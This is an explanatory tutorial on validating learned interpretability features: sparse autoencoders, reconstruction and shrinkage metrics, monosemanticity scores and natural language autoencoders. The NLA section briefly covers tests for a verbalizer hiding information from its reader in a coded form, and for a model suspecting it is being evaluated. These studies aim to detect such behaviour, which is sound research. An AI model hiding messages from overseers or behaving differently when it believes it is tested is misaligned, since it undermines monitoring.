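# How to validate learned interpretability features

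## What a learned feature is and what can be claimed about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work on language models begins by splitting a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of learned features. A learned feature is a direction in the space of that activity, and a number that measures how strongly the feature is active on a given input. Researchers then attach a meaning to the feature, such as "Korean text" or "legal contracts". Validating the feature means finding out whether that meaning is right and whether the feature affects what the model does.

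A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 entries. Researchers call the entries neurons in the parts of a network that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but many respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A monosemantic unit would respond to only one concept, meaning a property of the input that a person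 can name.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed it using very small networks. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give every concept its own direction and still have far more concepts than dimensions. However, when one concept is present, it produces some false signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. If each concept is absent from most inputs, concepts rarely occur together and this interference does little harm.

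Elhage and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct five artificial features from a two-dimensional representation. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

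Nobody has shown that large language models use superposition throughout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis and cites recent work that finds some neurons easier to interpret than the usual account suggests. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features, each on its own neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The hypothesis also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some models represent days and months in a circle, which no single direction can capture,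 though the interpretation of that evidence is disputed.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from many examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on activation vectors from one place in a model. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did the pioneering work on language models. The SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

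z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias b_enc and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, z, has one entry for each learned feature, which is the feature's activation value. A feature fires when this value is above zero. The decoder turns z back into an activation vector, the reconstruction x̂. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation value, plus a constant b_dec. The whole set of features is called the dictionary. Many papers call the features latents to avoid assuming that they are the model's own units.

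Dictionaries have many more features than the vectors they describe have entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, or 32 features for every entry in the vector. Their settings allowed between 80 and 320 features to fire on an average token. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, so it doesn't estimate how many concepts a model has. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were live.

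The original training loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation values, and the constant λ sets its weight. Researchers would like to keep L0, the number of features active at once, low. But L0 stays the same when an activation value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers use the L1 penalty instead.

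Training could lower the substitute penalty without making anything sparser, by making all the values small and all the decoder directions long to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Even then, the penalty pushes down the value of every active feature, including those that should be strongly active, which is called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the penalty altogether. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so training mainly minimises reconstruction error.

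Five designs recur in the literature, and they differ mostly in how they keep z sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for the rest.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input, so that the researcher sets L0 directly.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, applies the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that one input may use a single feature and another more than 80.
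- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times over, from nested portions of its dictionary, which discourages narrow features from taking over the work of general ones.

### One encoding, worked through

Suppose that one feature in a dictionary has the label "the passage is about a legal contract". The feature is invented, and so are its numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, let the activation vector have two entries and the dictionary three features, with these directions:

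- contract: (1, 0)
- French text: (−0.5, 0.866)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.866)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to illustrate superposition because it fits three features into two dimensions. Suppose the biases are zero, σ is ReLU, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. The encoder then takes the dot product of x with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

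An English lease produces x = (2, 0). The totals are 2 for contract, −1 for French and −1 for recipe. ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative totals to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which equals x.

A lease in French might have the French direction present with strength 2 and the contract direction with strength 1. Its activation vector is then 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0, 1.732). The totals are 0 for contract, 1.5 for French and −1.5 for recipe, so z = (0, 1.5, 0). The contract feature does not activate, even though the text is a contract, because the French direction adds −1 to its total and cancels the 1 from the contract direction. The decoder returns (−0.75, 1.299), and the squared error is 0.75.

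The error here comes from the encoder, which fails to activate the decoder's direction for contracts. That direction is correct, and the decoder would have rebuilt the vector perfectly from z = (1, 2, 0).

The English lease also shows shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, a contract value of 2 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.8. A value of 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76, which is the lowest possible for this input. The L1 penalty therefore lowers the contract value to 1.8 when the true strength is 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps the value at 2, but it doesn't help with the French lease, where the contract total was already zero before selection.

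An SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In most SAEs the two have separate weights, so one can be right while the other is wrong. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small model with known features. Some of the learned features had decoder directions that matched a known feature almost exactly, but they never fired when that feature was present. Someone who validated these features by comparing directions alone would have accepted them, and would then have missed the known features when using them to monitor the model.

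The two standard interventions differ in whether their effect depends on the encoder. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, so it has no effect on an input where the feature is already inactive, such as the French lease. Steering sets the activation to a chosen level and adds the decoder direction whether or not the encoder would have activated the feature. Steering can therefore change the model's output on a passage where ablation has no effect.

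### A dictionary, a feature and a label

When people say that a model's "features" have passed a test, they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A claim may be about the dictionary as a whole. Reconstruction error is evidence for this kind of claim, since it depends on all the features that fire together. The average over 73,728 features can be good even if a contract feature is useless.

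They may mean a single feature, defined by its firing pattern and direction. Whether the contract feature fires on leases and employment agreements but not on wedding vows depends on the SAE and the texts, not on whether anyone has named the feature.

Or they may mean the label. Training an SAE does not produce labels. A person, or now often a language model, has to look at the passages on which a feature fires and describe what they have in common, as in the automated scoring included in the SAE benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The label can be wrong even if the feature responds to a single concept. Suppose the contract feature fires on any text that imposes formal obligations, including statutes and the rules of a chess tournament. It may still respond to one concept, and rewriting the label would fix the problem. If instead it fires on contracts and on knitting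 patterns, no short label will describe it accurately.

### Five questions

The claims that researchers make about learned features come down to five questions. For the contract feature and its dictionary they look like this.

1. Does the dictionary preserve the activity? If the model runs on x̂ in place of x, it should predict the next word of a lease about as well as before.
2. Does the feature respond to one concept? It should fire on most contracts and on little else, and in particular it should ignore sentences about contracting a disease.
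3. Can people recognise that concept? A reader who sees a sample of the passages should arrive at "contracts" without prompting, or should be able to use the label to pick out new passages on which the feature fires.
4. Does the model's output depend on the feature? Setting it to zero in the middle of a lease should make contract language less likely, without damaging the model's grammar or its arithmetic.
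5. Does all this survive rewording, new data and retraining? The feature should still fire on a lease in plain English and on contracts from another source, and a second SAE, trained from a different random start, should contain something like it.

Barez and colleagues instead propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods in general. Four correspond closely to the claims here: completeness to preserving the activity, human interpretability to recognition by people, causal validity to dependence of the output, and stability to survival. The fifth, attribution faithfulness, is whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it. They have no separate dimension for responding to one concept, probably because their scheme also covers methods that do not produce features.

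Shi and colleagues instead grade claims on six levels. The lowest is that some trace of a feature is present in the activations, and the highest is that an account built from features predicts the model's behaviour in situations it was not fitted to. They warn that establishing a claim at one level does not establish the claim at the next. For instance, a feature's value can be read accurately from the activations even when the data do not determine which directions generated them.

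### Why there is no answer key

All five questions are harder to answer because there is no list of a real model's correct features to compare against. The model's designers chose the architecture and the training data, and training produced the internal representation without recording what any direction was for. Karvonen and colleagues give the lack of such a list as the reason researchers train SAEs on substitutes such as sparsity and reconstruction error.

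Labelled text does not establish which concepts a model uses. Labels can identify the passages about contracts, but they don't show whether the model has a unit for contracts, separate units for leases and loan agreements, or only a broader one for formal obligation. If a feature doesn't match the labels, the SAE may be defective, or the feature may accurately reflect a model that uses different categories. Some of the model's concepts may also have no human name, and Barez and colleagues define "concept" in a way that allows for this.

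Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and settled, without much confidence, on a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Nobody can check a given feature against this definition, because the network it refers to is hypothetical.

The training loss cannot replace the missing ground truth either. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single feature per input, by having a separate direction for each activation. It would be as sparse as possible but would contain no information about how the model is organised.

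Researchers can check learned features exactly only on artificial data for which they know the true features, the directions that make up each activation vector. Korznikov and colleagues built their data from randomly drawn directions. Bal trained a very small network on artificial inputs and read the learned directions from its weights. How well these results carry over to a language model depends on how closely the data resemble the model's real activations, which is hard to judge without knowing the model's true features.

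## How much of the model's activity the features reconstruct

Researchers usually check reconstruction first, since it needs no labels or judgement about what the features mean. They compare the model's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, then replace the original vectors with these reconstructions as the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get.

### Running the check

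The check uses held-out text, which the SAE did not see during training. The researcher runs the model on it and records the activation vector x at the SAE's layer for each token. The choice of tokens matters a little because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) left out the first 200 tokens of every passage for this reason.

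The SAE then encodes and decodes each vector to produce x̂, and the researcher averages L0 and the squared error over all the tokens. The same error can be large for one model and tiny for another, so researchers usually compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Gao and colleagues instead report the fraction on the right, where lower is better.

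Explained variance is risky for comparisons between models. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) compares SAEs with eight active features on the middle layers of two models. The SAE for the 410-million-parameter model explained 96.1% of the variance, against 80.7% for the 70-million-parameter model. It scored higher only because the larger model's activations varied about 18 times as much. Its squared error per token was almost four times as large, and it did worse at preserving its model's predictions.

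To measure the effect on predictions, the researcher runs the model again with x̂ in place of x, so the later layers receive the reconstruction. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. If the loss rises from 2.5 to 2.7 with the SAE in place, the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls from 8.2% to 6.7%.

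Many papers put this rise on a scale by comparing it with the damage from setting the whole activation vector to zero. Karvonen and colleagues use this formula in SAEBench:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 12.5, the dictionary recovers (12.5 − 2.7) / (12.5 − 2.5) = 98% of the loss. But the percentage depends on how bad the baseline is. If a milder substitute, such as the average activation, raises the loss only to 7.5, the same dictionary recovers 4.8 / 5 = 96%. The unrecovered share doubles from 2% to 4%, although the dictionary still raises the loss by 0.2.

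Gao and colleagues object that the standard baseline, zeroing the activations, does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Their dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. They think comparing models by training compute is more natural, though it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for that family of models.

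The loss also ignores everything except the token that actually came next. Suppose that at some point in a lease the model gives "tenant" a probability of 0.2, "landlord" 0.7 and "recipe" 0.1. With the SAE in place, it gives "tenant" 0.2, "landlord" 0.1 and "recipe" 0.7. If the next word is "tenant", the loss has not changed at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions, P without the SAE and Q with it:

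D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence here is 1.17, and it would be 0 if the two distributions were the same. Gurnee (2024) prefers KL divergence for this reason in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. A commenter on the post was less sure, since some differences on other tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. Reporting both numbers avoids having to settle this.

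A low KL divergence doesn't imply a low squared error. Some researchers train "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output directly. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that these SAEs generally have a low KL divergence but a high squared error, and that they might preserve the output through a different computational path in the later layers. To discourage this, one variant also penalises errors in the later layers' activations.

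### Comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity

Letting more features fire on each token, which raises L0, generally lowers the reconstruction error. As L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation vector, reconstruction becomes trivial, but a reader then has to make sense of hundreds of features per token. Because of this trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, an error figure is hard to interpret without its L0.

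Bal trained SAEs with the L1 penalty and with TopK on the same small artificial model, always with 128 features. Four of the results show the problem:

| Method | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 |
| L1 penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 |
| L1 penalty | 10.7 | 0.0033 |

At similar L0, TopK has a lower error than the L1 penalty in both comparisons. Comparing the L1 dictionary at an L0 of 10.7 with the TopK dictionary at 4.0 would misleadingly suggest that the L1 penalty reconstructs three times as well. The dictionaries should also have the same number of features, since a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily.

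Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing the whole curves. They regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. In their benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on these measures but much better at separating concepts.

Squared error is a reasonable guide to the effect on predictions when the dictionaries share a design. Gao and colleagues found that, at fixed L0, the rise in loss and the KL divergence both followed squared error closely as the dictionary grew. Squared error is a weaker guide across designs, since their TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than the alternatives did at the same squared error.

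### The shrinkage test

Some reconstruction error comes from choosing the wrong features, and some from giving the right features the wrong strengths. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues recorded which features the encoder activated on each input. They then kept that choice and the decoder fixed and adjusted the strengths of the active features, keeping them non-negative, to minimize the squared error.

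In the earlier worked example, the test detects the shrunken contract value in the English lease but not the contract feature's failure to fire in the French lease. Refitting moves the English lease's contract value from 1.8 back to 2, which removes the error. In the French lease, the French feature already has the best strength it can have alone, so refitting changes nothing.

In July 2026 Bal ran the test on 5,000 held-out activations from the artificial model, with both designs at an L0 of about 4. Refitting lowered the L1 dictionary's error by 91.2% and raised its strengths by 22.5% on average. The TopK dictionary's error also fell, by 64.8%, but its average strength changed by only 0.05%. The evidence for shrinkage is that refitting mostly raises the strengths. Lower error alone is not enough, because an encoder can produce inaccurate strengths without any penalty pushing them down.

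Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-2 small, where refitting raised the strengths in ReLU dictionaries but not in TopK ones. Refitting closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from something other than removing shrinkage, such as a better choice of features or better decoder directions. This test is worth running on an L1 dictionary before ranking its features by strength or setting an alarm threshold on strength.

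### What the reconstruction leaves out

Much of the error x − x̂ can usually be predicted from the activation x, so it is not just featureless noise, which would matter little for interpretation. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from x to the error for published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map typically predicted about half of the error vector, with a range from 15% to 72%. A second linear fit predicted the error's squared length, usually explaining over 70% of the variance and often over 90%. If shrinkage were the main cause of this predictability, the predicted part of the error would have pointed in almost the same direction as x, but it did not.

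They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed. This suggests that this part of the error does not consist of features that a bigger dictionary would learn.

They trained one new SAE on the predictable part of the error and a second on the unpredictable part. The second SAE left more of its target's variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest and come from the errors of one dictionary. But both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither can be assumed harmless.

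In GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up across the passage could not explain it. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

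The random baseline probably made the SAE error look more harmful than it is. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where the model is insensitive. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two activations from unrelated text, scaled it to the size of the SAE error and added it to x. They also tried synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Compared with these baselines, the SAE error was not unusually harmful, although the results varied from layer to layer.

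SAE error does more damage than arbitrary noise and about as much as a realistic disturbance of the same size. This would be expected if the error lies along directions that the model uses. The dictionary's directions could still be correct, because, as another commenter on Gurnee's post observed, small mistakes in the strengths of correct features would also fall along those directions. Either way, a small error can contain information that the model needs.

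### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) uses text in place of an SAE's feature values. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction's squared error is small.

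Training from scratch was unstable, so the team first trained both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after this step, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the team also measured several other things.

Five evaluations tested whether a grader could recover facts that an activation should contain from its description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Further tests checked whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor in a hidden code, through odd word choices. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the explained variance only a little, so most of the information was in the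 ordinary meaning of the words.

To check whether the descriptions were true, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each one into claims and compared them with the passage that had produced the activation. For Opus 4.6, the passage supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that the deletion test is only a weak check on any single claim.

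Comparing a description with the passage can't verify claims about what the model is planning or suspects. To test a claim about planning, the team took a case where Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. To check claims that the model suspected it was in a test, they varied the conditions. Mentions of testing were more common in descriptions from evaluations than in those from ordinary use, and tended to be less common when the prompts were more realistic.

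Later work gives less reason to trust the text of the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In each, the source passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When they trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's team had found a roughly flat rate of false claims. A claim that the passage doesn't support may still describe the activation accurately, since a model may represent things that the passage never states, but invented quotations and names are hard to explain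 this way.

One of their examples shows how false text can be rewarded. The source passage gives a performer's stage name and real name. The description gives several different false real names, but it conveys that the passage is revealing someone's real name, which helps the reconstructor. True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the text correctly says it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no text. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that credits such information, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

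Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, ran the most direct test of whether good reconstruction requires true text. They trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B normally and another starting from descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false. The normal NLA reached an explained variance of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible given the passage. Even in the normal NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The model and training set were both small. The two scores may be close partly because both NLAs quoted the last token correctly, since an NLA trained only on descriptions of the last token reached 0.67.

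Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text may be enough to identify an activation without describing it correctly. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, obtained descriptions that could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately, by how much reconstruction worsens without it and by whether an independent linear classifier can find the same information in the activation.

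### Why a good score certifies no single feature

Good reconstruction doesn't verify an SAE's individual features either, and averaging over tokens hides faults in rare features especially well. Suppose the contract feature fires on one token in 10,000, the error on those tokens is about average, and removing the feature would double it. The dictionary's average error would rise by 0.01%, too little to notice.

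A good reconstruction score does not show that the dictionary has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often reconstruct about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. In Bal's artificial model, the dictionary with the lowest error recovered only 11% of the true features. In principle, a dictionary of rotated directions can reconstruct as well as the correct one.

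The reconstruction error also doesn't show when the directions have settled. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) found that reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but that SAEs trained from different random weights kept converging on similar directions for more than 1,000 further passes.

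## Whether a feature responds to one concept

Researchers check a feature by comparing the passages on which it fires with the passages that contain the concept. Its precision is lower if it fires where the concept is absent, and its recall is lower if it doesn't fire where the concept is present. The word "monosemantic" suggests only precision, but a feature with poor recall misses many passages that contain its concept.

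### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 passages concern contracts, and that the contract feature fires on 900 passages, of which 720 concern contracts.

| | Contract | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Feature is silent | 280 | 98,820 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The feature's precision is 720 / 900 = 80%, and its recall is 720 / 1,000 = 72%. But its 50 strongest firings are all on passages about contracts, so someone who read only those would estimate its precision at 100%. Of the other 850, 21% are on passages about something else. The researcher therefore has to sample the whole range of activations, for instance by dividing it into bands, reading some passages from each and weighting each band by its number of firings.

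That sample still gives only the precision. The passages about contracts that the feature misses are among the 99,100 that don't activate it, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about three. It is much easier to collect passages already known to concern contracts and count how many activate the feature.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set, even when the feature itself is unchanged. This feature fires on 0.18% of the passages that are not about contracts. In a balanced set of 1,000 contracts and 1,000 other passages, it would fire on 720 contracts and about two others, for a precision of 99.7%.

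Someone then has to read the 180 false firings to find out whether only the label is wrong or the feature is polysemantic.

### Sparse probing with labelled data

Sparse probing automates the comparison when labelled passages are available. The researcher runs the passages through the model and the SAE and records one value per feature for each passage, such as the maximum over its tokens. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on only the k features that best separate passages with the concept from those without it. The classifier's score on held-out passages measures how well those k features predict whether the concept is present. A common score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The contract feature's own firings have an F1 of 76%.

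With k = 1, the method tests whether one feature is enough to detect the concept. If the score is poor at k = 1 but good at k = 5, the concept is probably spread across several features. The held-out passages are essential because the best of 73,728 features may score well on the training passages by luck.

The method assumes that the labelled passages differ mainly in the concept. If the contracts come from a legal archive and the other passages come from cooking blogs, a feature for formal English would score well. Statutes and court reports make better negative examples. Karvonen and colleagues checked their benchmark scores, including sparse probing, by comparing SAEs trained on a real model with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised one. The real model's SAEs generally scored much higher, though the team cautions that most of the scores are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

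A classifier's score reduces each feature's activations to one decision. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead compare the full distribution of a unit's activations on one concept with its distribution on others. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This comparison retains information about activation strength, but it still needs labels.

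Labelled data also show how often one feature covers a whole human concept. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, used HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe words by small units of meaning called sememes. They ran about 123,000 English entries through three language models and looked in every layer for the feature that best matched each sememe. A single feature was enough for only about 1% of sememes. Most needed more than six features, drawn from different layers, and combining features helped mainly by raising recall. Manual inspection showed that some apparent errors were entries that fitted a sememe but lacked the annotation in HowNet. Even so, learned features seem to normally have poor recall for human concepts.

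### The MonoSemanticity score

Labelling enough data for thousands of features is impractical, so several measures ask only whether the inputs that activate a feature resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced one for images, the MonoSemanticity score. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images n and m. If a_n is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is an average over all pairs of different images, weighted by activation:

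MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature that fires on 1% of images could score at most 0.0001. The paper reports scores up to 1, so the researchers must have computed the weighted average.

The same arithmetic works for text. Suppose a feature fires on two contracts with strength 1 and on a knitting pattern with strength 0.5. The contracts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the pattern. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the pattern's activation falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.77. Weak activations have little effect on the score unless there are many of them.

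To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people pairs of image grids and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each grid held the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. They collected 1,000 comparisons from 71 people and took the majority of three votes for each. The votes agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, barely above chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1. When they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. The study is decent evidence that the score tracks visual similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly, but people never saw images that activated it more weakly.

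Sparser dictionaries scored higher but reconstructed less. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the dictionary explained 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the average score was 0.07 and the dictionary explained 75% of the variance.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of encoder. In the last layer of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the original units averaged 0.0135 with one encoder and 0.48 with another. Features averaged 0.12 to 0.23 with the first encoder and 0.54 to 0.62 with the second, depending on the dictionary. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute this to anisotropy, meaning that an encoder's vectors crowd around one direction. Two arbitrary images have an average similarity of 0.52 in their CLIP encoder, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A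 score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with CLIP but quite high with DINOv3.

The comparison between SAE features and the original units also looks less impressive than it first appears. With the first encoder, the original units' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002. These units have some value on every image, so after rescaling, nearly every image probably gets a sizeable weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the unit responds to most strongly. Part of the gap in scores must come from features usually being zero.

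### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside encoder by comparing images through the SAE itself. For each image, they list the features whose activations exceed their averages over the training data. To score a feature, they take up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it, divide the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, and average this ratio across the pairs. The ratio, called the Jaccard index, is a special case of a similarity measure by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

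Suppose a lease activates the features for contracts, money, property and landlords, and a job offer activates those for contracts, money, salaries and companies. The two documents share two of the six features, so the pair scores 0.33.

The measure assumes that inputs that share a concept also share a context. A feature for bird wings tends to fire together with features for beaks and feathers, so it gets a high score. A good feature for contracts might not score highly, because leases, job offers and software licences have little else in common. Near-copies of the same feature would inflate one another's scores by firing together.

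Filus and Pokuciński validated the Tversky score mainly against other measurements. Its rank correlation with the older MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 dictionaries trained on DINOv3, where anisotropy is lowest. The Tversky score also fell as the images that activated a feature became more varied, often with a correlation below −0.9. In one case where the two scores disagreed, the Tversky score was 0.12 for a feature active on islands and musical instruments, and 0.05 for a feature active on animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second. The Tversky ranking looks better here, but the strong correlation between the scores elsewhere can't show which of them is right when they disagree.

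### The largest coherent subset

Hu and colleagues use a more direct measure. They score a feature as |S_max| / |S|, where S is the set of inputs that activate it and S_max is the largest subset of S whose members share one meaning. If the 720 contracts are the largest such subset of the 900 inputs that activate the contract feature, it scores 720 / 900 = 0.8, the same as its precision. Unlike precision, this score can be computed without choosing a label in advance. But if the other 180 inputs are statutes, a reader who accepts "formal obligation" as one meaning would give the same feature a score of 1.

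Hu and colleagues evaluated features manually and compared the results with a geometric property of the dictionary they call stability. If at most K features are active at once, and every two feature directions overlap by less than 1 / (2K − 1), then each activation vector can be split into those features in only one way. For K = 20, the limit is about 0.026. Real dictionaries contain some pairs that break this condition, so the stability score is the highest quantile of overlaps and active-feature counts at which the condition still holds. They regard this uniqueness as necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity.

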